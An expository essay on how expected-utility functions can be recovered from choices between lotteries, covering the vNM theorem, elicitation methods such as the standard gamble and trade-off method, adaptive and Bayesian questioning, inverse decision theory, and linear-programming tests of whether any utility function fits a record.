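# Recovering an expected-utility function from observed choices

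## What choices between lotteries can reveal

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the result is uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each result, and the theory's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Someone who knows the utilities can use the rule to make a choice. An observer can also use it in reverse, by watching a person choose between gambles and looking for utilities under which the chosen gambles have the highest expected utility. The idea of measuring utility from gambles goes back to the 1920s, though the rule itself is nearly two centuries older.

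### From money to utility

In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote to his colleague Nicolas Bernoulli about a coin-tossing game. The game pays one coin if heads first comes up on the first toss, two if it first comes up on the second, and the payment doubles with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the average payment, so the average is infinite. Yet no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play. In the letter, which appears in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Cramer explained that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. In a postscript he supposed that the pleasure of a sum grows as its square root, so that 40 million coins give twice as much pleasure as 10 million. Under that assumption, the game is worth a little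 under three coins.

Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli generalized this idea in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954, from the Latin of 1738). He thought that a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances, would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. No rule based only on the money can justify both choices. Bernoulli therefore averaged the utilities of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves, and he assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the owner's wealth. On that assumption, staking 50 ducats on a fair coin toss is as bad as a certain loss of about 13 ducats for a player who has 100, but only about six for a player who has 200.

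Cramer and Bernoulli both started from a guess about utility and worked out how a sensible person would gamble. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, started instead from a person's preferences between gambles and asked what utilities, if any, those preferences imply.

### Outcomes, lotteries, preferences and choices

An outcome is a result that the chooser cares about, such as a holiday in Cardiff. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Requiring the probabilities to be known restricts the theory a good deal. A mountaineer who has to judge the weather before a climb does not face a lottery in this sense, so an observer would have to infer the mountaineer's beliefs as well as utilities from the choices made.

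A preference is a comparison between two lotteries. A person weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B if they find A at least as good as B. The preference is strict if they don't also find B at least as good as A, and they are indifferent if they do. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists regard preference as a judgement that explains choice, whereas in the "revealed preference" tradition, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choice behaviour. The first view suits the recovery problem better because it allows a person to like two things equally and still pick one, or to pick the wrong one by accident.

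A ranking of outcomes is not enough to decide between gambles. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10, walking dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is unchanged, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Utilities that guide choices between gambles must therefore carry information about the distances between outcomes, and preferences between lotteries reveal that information.

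### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four conditions, or axioms, about preferences between lotteries. The examples concern a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Example: the traveller can rank Bangkok against a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, if only as a tie.
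- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Example: the traveller who puts Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also puts Cardiff above Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Example: a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is just as good as Bangkok for sure.
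- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with any third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of M with it. Example: the traveller would rather toss a coin for Bangkok or Cardiff than for Amsterdam or Cardiff.

Each axiom has its critics. The Stanford entry objects to completeness because it is far from obvious that anyone must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity conflicts with many people's feeling that no chance of death, however small, could be worth ten dollars, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

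The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a traveller holds a ticket to Amsterdam, finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, yet strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. The traveller should be willing to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a small sum to get Amsterdam back. This leaves the traveller with the original ticket and less money, and the cycle could be repeated. The argument assumes that people should be happy to trade whenever they find the new thing at least as good as the old. The philosopher Larry Temkin raises a different worry about transitivity. If speed matters most in comparing one car with a second, safety in comparing the second with a third, and beauty in comparing the first with the third, it is hard to see why the three judgements should be transitive. John Broome replies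 that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with.

These arguments are about whether a rational person must obey the axioms, but someone trying to recover a utility function mainly needs to know whether the particular chooser does.

### The theorem, and what it leaves open

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Assume too that the chooser treats a lottery of lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the chooser's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the chooser weakly prefers L to M exactly when

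EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes x₁ to xₙ. A function of this kind is a vNM utility function.

The traveller's case shows how to build a utility function. The worst outcome, Amsterdam, gets utility 0, and the best, Cardiff, gets utility 1. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets utility 0.75. Every other outcome gets its utility in the same way. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble between best and worst, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the chooser prefers the lottery where it is larger.

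The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be at 4, three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers are four times the old ones plus one. The general relation is

v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a greater than zero,

which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. It changes no preference between lotteries: since the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, every expected utility also gets multiplied by a and raised by b, and the order stays put. Nor is there any other freedom. Suppose v is any second function that represents the traveller's preferences. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 gamble, so v must put Bangkok three quarters of the way from its value for Amsterdam to its value for Cardiff. Once v has values for the worst and best outcomes, the rest follow. Squaring the utilities, for instance, keeps the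 ranking of the cities but moves Bangkok to about 0.56, below a gamble that is still worth 0.75, and so misstates a preference the traveller actually has.

Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different size, but if one temperature gap is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Choices between lotteries reveal the ratios of gaps between utilities, but no natural zero or unit. They also don't reveal how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two travellers could have identical preferences over every lottery while one thinks Cardiff a dream come true and the other thinks it merely the best of a bad lot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

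The theorem shows that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have objected that being representable in this way is different from having a utility function in one's head, since other representations fit the same preferences. The difference hardly matters for predicting further choices, but it matters more to anyone who reads the numbers as a measure of what the chooser wants.

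### What an observer has to work with

The theorem assumes a preference between every pair of lotteries, and even two outcomes give infinitely many lotteries. An observer has only a choice record, a finite list of questions with the option the chooser took in each. Some of those choices may be mistakes, and the record doesn't show which.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) describes an experimenter, Alice, who shows a subject, Bob, pairs of options. Bob must take exactly one from each pair. A preference rationalises his choices if, in every pair, it ranks the option he took at least as high as the one he left. Indifference between all options meets this condition whatever Bob chooses. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is therefore consistent with every possible set of choices, so it can't predict which option Bob will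 take.

Alice therefore has to rule out some preferences before she starts. The main condition that Chambers and colleagues impose is local strictness, which requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option very close to x is strictly preferred to some option very close to y. Complete indifference fails this condition, but any non-constant vNM utility function passes it, because one can always add a small probability of the best outcome to x or of the worst outcome to y. Given local strictness and some technical conditions, including conditions on which questions Alice asks, every sequence of preferences that rationalises Bob's growing record converges on his true one. At any finite point, a range of utility functions will usually still fit, and the convergence result does not establish how fast that range shrinks.

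Recovering the preference is also not quite the same as recovering the utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) argue in *Recovering Utility* that, contrary to the common view, a representation's uniqueness is not enough to make it recoverable from data. Even where utility is unique in the theorem's sense, a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger records of choices and still converge to the wrong function. For example, dividing the traveller's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on gives a sequence of functions that each represent the traveller's preferences perfectly. But the sequence approaches 0 for all three cities, which represents complete indifference. With a finite set of outcomes, fixing the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 throughout prevents this.

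Indifference causes a subtler problem, because someone who likes two options equally will still choose one, and that choice looks the same as a strict preference. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, distinguishes the preference that a person's behaviour displays from the one that reflects his or her tastes, and builds on a test that the statistician Leonard Savage had suggested. The test adds a small sum of money to the option that the person turned down. Any bonus, however small, should reverse the choice if the person was indifferent, but a small enough bonus should not reverse it if the preference was strict. Telling the two apart for certain can take unlimited questions. A finite number can only bound the strength of the preference, since a choice that flips at a bonus of one penny may still reflect a preference worth half a penny.

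Another approach is to let people choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, had 138 laboratory subjects choose as many gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. One menu was later drawn at random to determine the reward. Subjects who had picked everything on that menu received a random item from it. Those who had picked only some of the items made a final choice, and lost part of a cash payment if that choice fell outside their earlier selection. Subjects therefore risked receiving a less preferred item if they picked everything without being indifferent, and risked losing money if they left out a favourite. In menus of two, subjects took both options about 16% of the time. Of the 100 subjects whose choices came reasonably close to maximising some utility function, 83% showed at least one indifference between different items.

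The goods were gift cards and involved no risk, so the 16% does not carry over directly to lotteries. The design also gave indifferent subjects no positive reason to tick both boxes, so it may have missed some indifference. Still, the result suggests that in an ordinary record with one answer per question, a fair number of the answers may come from people who were indifferent.

### Two teachers with the same ranking

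Suppose an observer, the learner, studies the choices of a person or program, the teacher. An experimenter has assigned a reward to each of four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, but the learner sees only the teacher's choices.

| Outcome | Hidden reward | Teacher A's utility | Teacher B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Y | 64 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Z | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Teacher A maximises expected reward, so A's utilities are the rewards divided by 100. Teacher B maximises the expected square root of reward, which is Cramer's formula. The roots are 0, 5, 8 and 10, and dividing by 10 puts them on the same scale from 0 to 1. No positive affine transformation turns one function into the other, because one that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 leaves every other value unchanged, and X has utility 0.25 for A but 0.5 for B.

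But both teachers rank the sure outcomes identically, with Z first, then Y, X and W. A learner who asks about all six pairs of outcomes will therefore get the same answers from each teacher, however often it repeats the questions. A choice between X for sure and a lottery with a 40% chance of Z and a 60% chance of W distinguishes them. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.4 for both teachers. Teacher A takes it because X has a utility of only 0.25 for A, while Teacher B takes X, which has a utility of 0.5 for B. Some lotteries don't distinguish the teachers. For example, both would choose a 90% chance of Z and a 10% chance of W over Y for sure.

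Teacher B chose X, which is worth 25 points of hidden reward, over a lottery worth 40 on average. A learner that recovered B's utility function perfectly and acted on it would make the same choice and earn 15 fewer points on average. Learning a teacher's utilities therefore doesn't guarantee earning the most hidden reward.

Learning from either teacher raises three questions: how the learner can infer the utility function from the answers, how much consistent evidence it needs, and how the inferred function compares with the hidden reward.

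## Choosing questions that reveal how much outcomes matter

Bangkok's utility of 0.75 came from matching it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. An observer can measure the utility of other outcomes the same way, by varying the probability of the best outcome to find where the chooser switches from the sure outcome to the gamble. This method is exact if the chooser obeys the axioms and makes no mistakes. Real people make mistakes and misjudge probabilities, so the measured utilities also depend on how the questions are asked.

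### Why an order is not enough

The observer can find the best and worst outcomes by asking only about sure outcomes. With the outcomes W, X, Y and Z, the observer can ask about W against X and Y against Z, then compare the two winners to find the best and the two losers to find the worst. These four questions leave the middle two, X and Y, unranked, but measuring their utilities will rank them anyway. This approach avoids more questions as the number of outcomes grows. Finding the best and worst of 100 outcomes takes 148 comparisons, whereas a full ranking can take at least 525. That is because 100 outcomes have about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders, and an answer isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining.

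Comparisons of this kind give only the order of the outcomes, so an observer can't use them to distinguish Teacher A from Teacher B. With u(W) = 0 and u(Z) = 1, all six comparisons are consistent with any values satisfying 0 < u(X) < u(Y) < 1. Offering a choice between X and a gamble on Z and W narrows the range for u(X), because it compares u(X) with the probability of Z, which the observer sets.

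Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, object that if people simply rate each outcome from 0 to 100, nothing ties the ratings to their choices between gambles. Even for someone who maximises expected utility, the ratings could be any increasing function of the utilities. For example, Teacher B might rate the outcomes by their rewards, giving X a score of 25, and still choose between gambles as if X had a utility of 0.5.

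### Finding a utility by bisection

The quickest way to find the switching probability is to halve the range of possible values with each question. Suppose the observer wants each teacher's utility for X, and offers a choice between X for sure and a gamble on Z and W. Suppose also that an indifferent teacher takes X.

| Question | Chance of Z offered to A | A takes | Range left for A | Chance of Z offered to B | B takes | Range left for B |
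|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | X (tie) | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | X (tie) | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.5625 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.2813 | 0.5313 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.5313 |
| 6 | 0.2656 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.2656 | 0.5156 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.5156 |
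| 7 | 0.2578 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.2578 | 0.5078 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.5078 |

After seven questions the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008, so seven are enough for a precision of 0.01. No scheme of two-way questions can guarantee that precision with six, because six answers can form only 64 patterns, and 64 ranges of width 0.01 don't cover the scale from 0 to 1. Six are enough if the estimate only has to be within 0.01 of the true value, because the middle of the remaining range is that close. Measuring Y as well takes another seven questions, which brings the total for each teacher to 18, including the four that found the extremes. For 100 outcomes the total would be 834.

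Bisection never repeats a question, which makes it efficient but also unable to detect a mistake. Suppose Teacher A mistakenly chooses X on the first question. The observer concludes that A's utility for X is at least 0.5 and asks only about higher probabilities from then on. A correctly takes the gamble every time. The resulting record is identical to Teacher B's and contains no contradiction, so the observer can't tell that A made a mistake.

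### Three ways to find a point of indifference

This procedure, which varies the probability and keeps the outcomes fixed, is called the standard gamble, or probability-equivalent method. It works for outcomes that don't come in degrees, such as cities or illnesses, because only the probability has to be finely adjustable.

In the certainty-equivalent method, the observer instead fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. This requires outcomes that can vary in small steps, such as money or years of life. Suppose a teacher can receive any reward from 0 to 100 points. A coin toss between 0 and 100 has a utility of 0.5. Teacher A finds it as good as 50 points for sure. Teacher B, whose utility is proportional to the square root of the points, finds it as good as 25. The observer can then offer B a coin toss between 0 and 25 and another between 25 and 100. B will find these as good as 6.25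 and 56.25 points for sure, so those rewards have utilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method, in which both options are gambles. The observer picks a probability p, two reference outcomes r and R, with R the better, and a starting outcome x₀. The chooser then names the outcome x₁ that would make these two gambles equally good:

- x₁ with probability p, and r otherwise;
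- x₀ with probability p, and R otherwise.

Equating the expected utilities and rearranging gives

p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)].

The observer now replaces x₀ with x₁ and asks for the outcome x₂ that makes the person indifferent again. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the difference in utility between x₁ and x₂ must equal the difference between x₀ and x₁. Repeating the question produces a sequence of outcomes whose utilities are evenly spaced.

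With a coin toss, reference rewards of 0 and 4, and a start at 4 points, Teacher B's ladder runs 4, 16, 36, 64, 100, with square roots of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Teacher A's runs 4, 8, 12, 16, 20. The observer could not have known in advance that four questions would cover almost the whole scale for B but only a small part of it for A. Wakker and Deneffe list this unpredictability among the method's disadvantages. They also list the greater effort of comparing two gambles and the need for one more answer than the other methods to measure the same number of utilities.

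### When the chooser distorts probabilities

Many people act as if a stated probability were higher or lower than it is. In the studies that Wakker and Deneffe review, people on average overweight chances below about one third and underweight higher ones. Suppose Teacher B does something similar, treating a 50% chance of the better outcome as 40% and a 60% chance as 50%.

With the standard gamble, B now switches from X to the gamble at a stated 60%, so the observer gives X a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5. With certainty equivalents, B values the coin toss between 0 and 100 at only 16 points, so the observer gives 16 points a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Both errors make B look more risk-averse than B's utilities alone imply. With the trade-off method, B's ladder becomes 4, 25, 64. These rewards differ from before, but their square roots (2, 5 and 8) are still evenly spaced, so the observer's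 conclusion is correct.

The trade-off method still works when the chooser distorts probabilities, because the same distorted weight appears in every question and cancels out. This requires the chooser to treat p the same way throughout. In some theories, including cumulative prospect theory, the weight also depends on which outcome in a gamble is the better one. To keep the weight the same, the observer chooses both reference outcomes from outside the range under study, for example below all the outcomes on the ladder. The observer doesn't need to know p, so the gambles can depend on an event such as "the surgery succeeds" instead of a stated probability.

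Wakker and Deneffe tried all three methods on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined choosing between operations that would affect how long they lived. Among the 41 subjects with usable answers, the ladders started at 6 years and the next four steps averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Under expected utility theory, the certainty equivalents should have matched the middle three values, but they averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4. The standard gamble was much further off. Its switching probabilities for those three steps should have been 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but they averaged 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875 among the 20 subjects who answered these questions. In a second experiment, with money, the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the ladders, but the standard gamble probabilities were again too high, at 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793.

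Wakker and Deneffe blame distorted probabilities for part of the gap. They suggest that the standard gamble also makes people pay more attention to the risk by asking them to name a probability. This seems plausible, but the payoffs were imaginary, and the trade-off questions always came first because the other questions used the answers to them. The experiments are good evidence that the methods give different results, but the case for trusting the trade-off method over the others rests more on the algebra.

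### How one error affects later answers

The trade-off method is robust, but its answers are chained. Each step starts from the previous answer, so an error in x₁ shifts every later outcome on the ladder. With the standard gamble, an error affects only the outcome in question. If the observer finds certainty equivalents by repeated coin tosses, an error in the utility of the midpoint carries over to the quarter points at half its size.

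Wakker and Deneffe expected the error in the ninth step of a ladder to be about three times that in the first, because independent errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, pointed out that the picture changes once the observer rescales the ladder to run from 0 to 1. The two ends are then exact by definition, and the uncertainty is greatest in the middle. For the i-th of n steps, the variance of the inferred utility is

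i(1 − i/n)σ²/w²,

where σ² is the variance of the error in one answer and w is the weight that the chooser gives to p. With four steps and a weight of one half, the error in the middle utility has a standard deviation of 2σ. The standard gamble would give σ, if its questions were equally prone to error.

To remedy this, Blavatskyy combines the methods. The observer first uses a short ladder to find the probability that the chooser treats as one half, then finds certainty equivalents using gambles at that probability instead of a true coin toss. If all three kinds of question are equally error-prone and the weight of p is at most one half, this gives the smallest total squared error for 19 or more outcomes. The result assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero, and it relies on a simplified account of how they compound. But the errors may not average out to zero. According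 to *Asymmetric noise and systematic biases* (2020), answers to trade-off questions may plausibly miss more in one direction than in the other, which would systematically bias the estimated utilities.

### Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers

Bisection is adaptive because each answer determines the next probability. When rewards can take any value, the observer also has to choose which reward to ask about. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, propose asking about the reward whose utility is least certain. The observer keeps track of every utility function that fits the answers so far, finds the reward at which the highest and lowest of these functions are furthest apart, and offers that reward against a gamble whose probability is halfway between their values there. Either answer halves the range of possible utilities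 for that reward.

Chen and colleagues get a starting range by assuming that the chooser prefers more to less, is averse to risk, and has a utility function whose slope never exceeds a known limit. Suppose that the limit is 0.02 of utility per point. (Teacher B's function is steeper than this near zero, but that doesn't affect the first two questions.) Before any answers, the utility of 50 points could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the widest range on the scale. The observer therefore offers a choice between 50 points and a 75% chance of 100, and both teachers take the gamble. This answer also narrows the range for other rewards, because a risk-averse chooser's utility curve can't bend upwards. The widest ranges are now at about 33 and 67 points. The utility of 33 points could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67, so the observer next offers a choice between 33 points and a 50% chance of 100. Teacher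 A takes the gamble and Teacher B takes the points.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, this method converges to the true utility function as the number of questions grows. In their simulations, it narrowed the set of possible utility functions much faster than picking the sure reward at random.

Polyhedral methods, which began in market research, represent a utility function as a point. For the four outcomes, the point's coordinates are u(X) and u(Y), and the ranking of the outcomes confines it to a triangle. Expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, so each answer about lotteries cuts the region of possible points along a straight line and shows which side the true point is on. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original method picks its questions. The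 observer finds the region's centre and longest axis, builds the two options from the points where that axis meets the boundary, and keeps the part of the region that agrees with the answer. The paper extends this method to money by approximating the utility curve with straight segments, adding joints as the questions introduce new amounts.

Their version assumes only that utility never falls as the amount grows, so it can handle someone who is cautious about some sums and risk-seeking about others. But its guarantee is weaker, because Chen and colleagues know of no proof that it always narrows the possibilities to a single function.

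Like bisection, these methods permanently exclude some utility functions after each answer, so a wrong answer can exclude the true one. According to *Ellipsoidal Methods*, the original polyhedral method does badly when errors are frequent. In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues use a similar range-halving procedure to measure how people weight probabilities. To detect errors, they suggest adding a few questions whose answers are already implied by earlier ones. If the chooser contradicts the earlier answers, they suggest looking for the curve that misclassifies the fewest answers. Running their whole procedure twice would also expose inconsistencies, and would still take about 21 questions on average, compared with 25 for bisection.

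A Bayesian observer assigns a probability to each possible utility function and revises those probabilities after each answer, without ruling any function out entirely. Suppose the observer thinks Teachers A and B are equally likely, and assumes that either would pick the less preferred option 10% of the time. The observer offers X against a 40% chance of Z. If the teacher takes X, the probability that the teacher is B rises to 0.9. If the teacher takes X again when the question is repeated, it rises to about 0.99. A slip can still mislead the observer, but later answers can correct the error. The observer can also see beforehand that offering Y against a 90% chance of Z wouldn't help distinguish the teachers, since both prefer the gamble and the odds would stay even.

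The drawback of the Bayesian approach is that the observer has to supply the starting probabilities and an error model, and the conclusions depend on both. Calculating with every possible utility curve is also hard. Chen and Liu (2026, *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*) note that most Bayesian work of this kind therefore considers only a finite number of outcomes.

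### Watching decisions instead of asking questions

Often the observer can't ask questions, and even when they can, people may choose differently when they read about a gamble than when they face one. In inverse decision theory, which statisticians introduced in the mid-2000s to study doctors' treatment decisions, the observer tries to recover preferences from decisions people make anyway. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how many such decisions an observer needs.

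Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating a healthy patient or by failing to treat a sick one. Four numbers describe the losses from treating or not treating each kind of patient, but as with utilities, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The observer can therefore set the loss from a correct decision to 0, from needless treatment to c, and from a missed heart attack to 1 − c. The single number c, which they call the loss parameter, then describes everything about the doctor's preferences that affects the decision.

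If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good exactly when q ≥ c. The doctor's threshold for treatment therefore equals the loss parameter c, and an observer who knows q for each patient can look for the value of q at which the doctor switches from not treating to treating.

The standard gamble is a special case in which a teacher chooses between X for sure and a gamble on Z and W. The same calculation then gives a loss parameter equal to u(X), which is 0.25 for Teacher A and 0.5 for Teacher B. But a passive observer can't set the probabilities and has to wait for informative cases to arise.

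Laidlaw and Russell show how long the wait is. Let p_c be roughly the density of cases around the threshold, so that the chance that a case falls within ε above it is at least p_c·ε, and likewise below it. Once the observer has seen one decision in each of these two intervals, any threshold that fits the record must lie within ε of the true one. The chance that m independent cases all miss a given interval is at most (1 − p_c·ε)ᵐ. It follows that

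m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and a precision of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 369 decisions, compared with seven questions by bisection. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method of analysis can do better in general than this rate of 1/(p_c·ε), apart from a constant factor.

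At the extreme, every case is obvious and p_c is zero. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so we can't learn from that decision how someone weighs freedom against public health. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if q is always 0 or 1, no amount of data will identify c. Two doctors with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 would treat the same patients, just as the two teachers always made the same choices between sure outcomes. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is more revealing, because reasonable people can disagree about it.

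Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who don't make the best possible use of all the evidence. Suppose a busy doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best decisions possible with those two readings. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack given those readings alone and look for a threshold on that probability. The formula for the number of decisions needed is the same as before, except that p_c is now the density of these recalculated probabilities. The proof requires that raising c never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat, which is true of any doctor who makes the best use of a fixed set of readings.

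Finding c is harder when the observer doesn't know which readings the doctor uses, since a cautious doctor with one set may behave much like a bold doctor with another. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can still find c, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε², so ten times the precision can take a hundred times the data. It also grows with the VC dimension of the rules the doctor might be using, which is the largest number of cases on which those rules could produce every possible pattern of decisions. The result also requires a smoothness condition. If a rule based on the wrong readings can closely imitate the doctor's decisions at the true value of c, such rules must also be able to imitate fairly closely what the doctor would do at nearby values. Laidlaw and Russell admit that this condition is not very intuitive, and they give a case in which c can't be identified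 without it.

These results all assume that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the patients' true condition, and that the doctor minimises expected cost. If the doctor distorts probabilities, the same problem arises as with the standard gamble, because the observer would mistake a distorted threshold for the real one.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that assuming only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, with no assumptions about how the doctor errs, is too weak to identify the loss parameter. In a hospital where almost every patient is either clearly having a heart attack or clearly not, a doctor who treats everyone above a probability of 0.4 may have a loss parameter of 0.4 and be making no mistakes. The doctor may instead have a loss parameter of 0.6 and be wrong about the few patients with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which adds very little to the average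 loss. The doctor is nearly optimal in both cases and makes the same decisions, so observing more patients would not show which loss parameter is correct.

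## Testing whether any utility function fits a record of choices

Bisection and the trade-off method always produce a utility function, even for someone who doesn't have one. To test whether a chooser has one, the learner needs a record of choices that could be inconsistent with every utility function, and a way to check whether it is. For choices between lotteries, the learner can check this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear inequalities.

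### Each choice is an inequality

Suppose someone takes lottery p and leaves lottery q. If this person maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent, then

(p₁ − q₁)u(x₁) + (p₂ − q₂)u(x₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)u(xₙ) > 0.

The learner knows the probabilities, so only the utilities are unknown. A record of 50 choices gives 50 inequalities of this kind, and a utility function rationalises the record if it satisfies all of them. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) uses strict inequalities to exclude complete indifference. As a result, the test treats every choice as a strict preference, even when the person was indifferent.

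Take three answers from Teacher B, with u(W) = 0 and u(Z) = 1 as before.

| B takes | B leaves | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40% chance of Z, otherwise W | u(X) > 0.4 |
| Y | Coin toss between X and Z | u(Y) > 0.5 + 0.5u(X) |
| 90% chance of Z, otherwise W | Y | u(Y) < 0.9 |

The first two answers put u(Y) above 0.7. The last two put u(X) below 0.8, although neither question compared X with a gamble on Z and W. u(X) must now be between 0.4 and 0.8, and u(Y) between 0.7 and 0.9. These ranges include B's true values of 0.5 and 0.8 but exclude Teacher A's values of 0.25 and 0.64. If the learner then offers B a choice between X and a 60% chance of Z, B will take the gamble, which lowers the upper limit on u(X) to 0.6.

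With more unknowns, the learner needs a computer program that chooses utilities to maximize the smallest margin by which any inequality holds. If that margin is positive, some utility function fits the record, and otherwise none does. For B's three answers, the largest margin is 0.08, with u(X) = 0.48 and u(Y) = 0.82. The learner can find the range for any one utility by running the program twice more, once to maximize that utility subject to the inequalities and once to minimize it. Lim and Strzalecki point out that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the record, even though there are infinitely many utility functions to consider.

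### How a record contradicts itself

Suppose that the gamble in the third question had offered only a 65% chance of Z, and that B took it by mistake. That choice implies that u(Y) is below 0.65, but the first two answers together imply that it is above 0.7, so no utilities fit. No two of the answers conflict, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal the problem.

To prove the contradiction, the learner can multiply the first inequality by 0.5 and add the other two:

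0.5[u(X) − 0.4] + [u(Y) − 0.5 − 0.5u(X)] + [0.65 − u(Y)] = −0.05.

Each bracket should be positive, but the unknown utilities cancel and the total is negative.

A proof of this kind exists for every record that no utility function fits. Either some utilities satisfy all the inequalities, or some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make the weighted differences between the chosen and rejected lotteries sum to zero. In B's case, they sum to zero once the learner adds B's preference for Z over W with a weight of 0.05. Lim and Strzalecki credit the general result to Peter Fishburn, who published *Separation theorems and expected utilities* in 1975. Finding the weights is also a linear program, the dual of the search for utilities.

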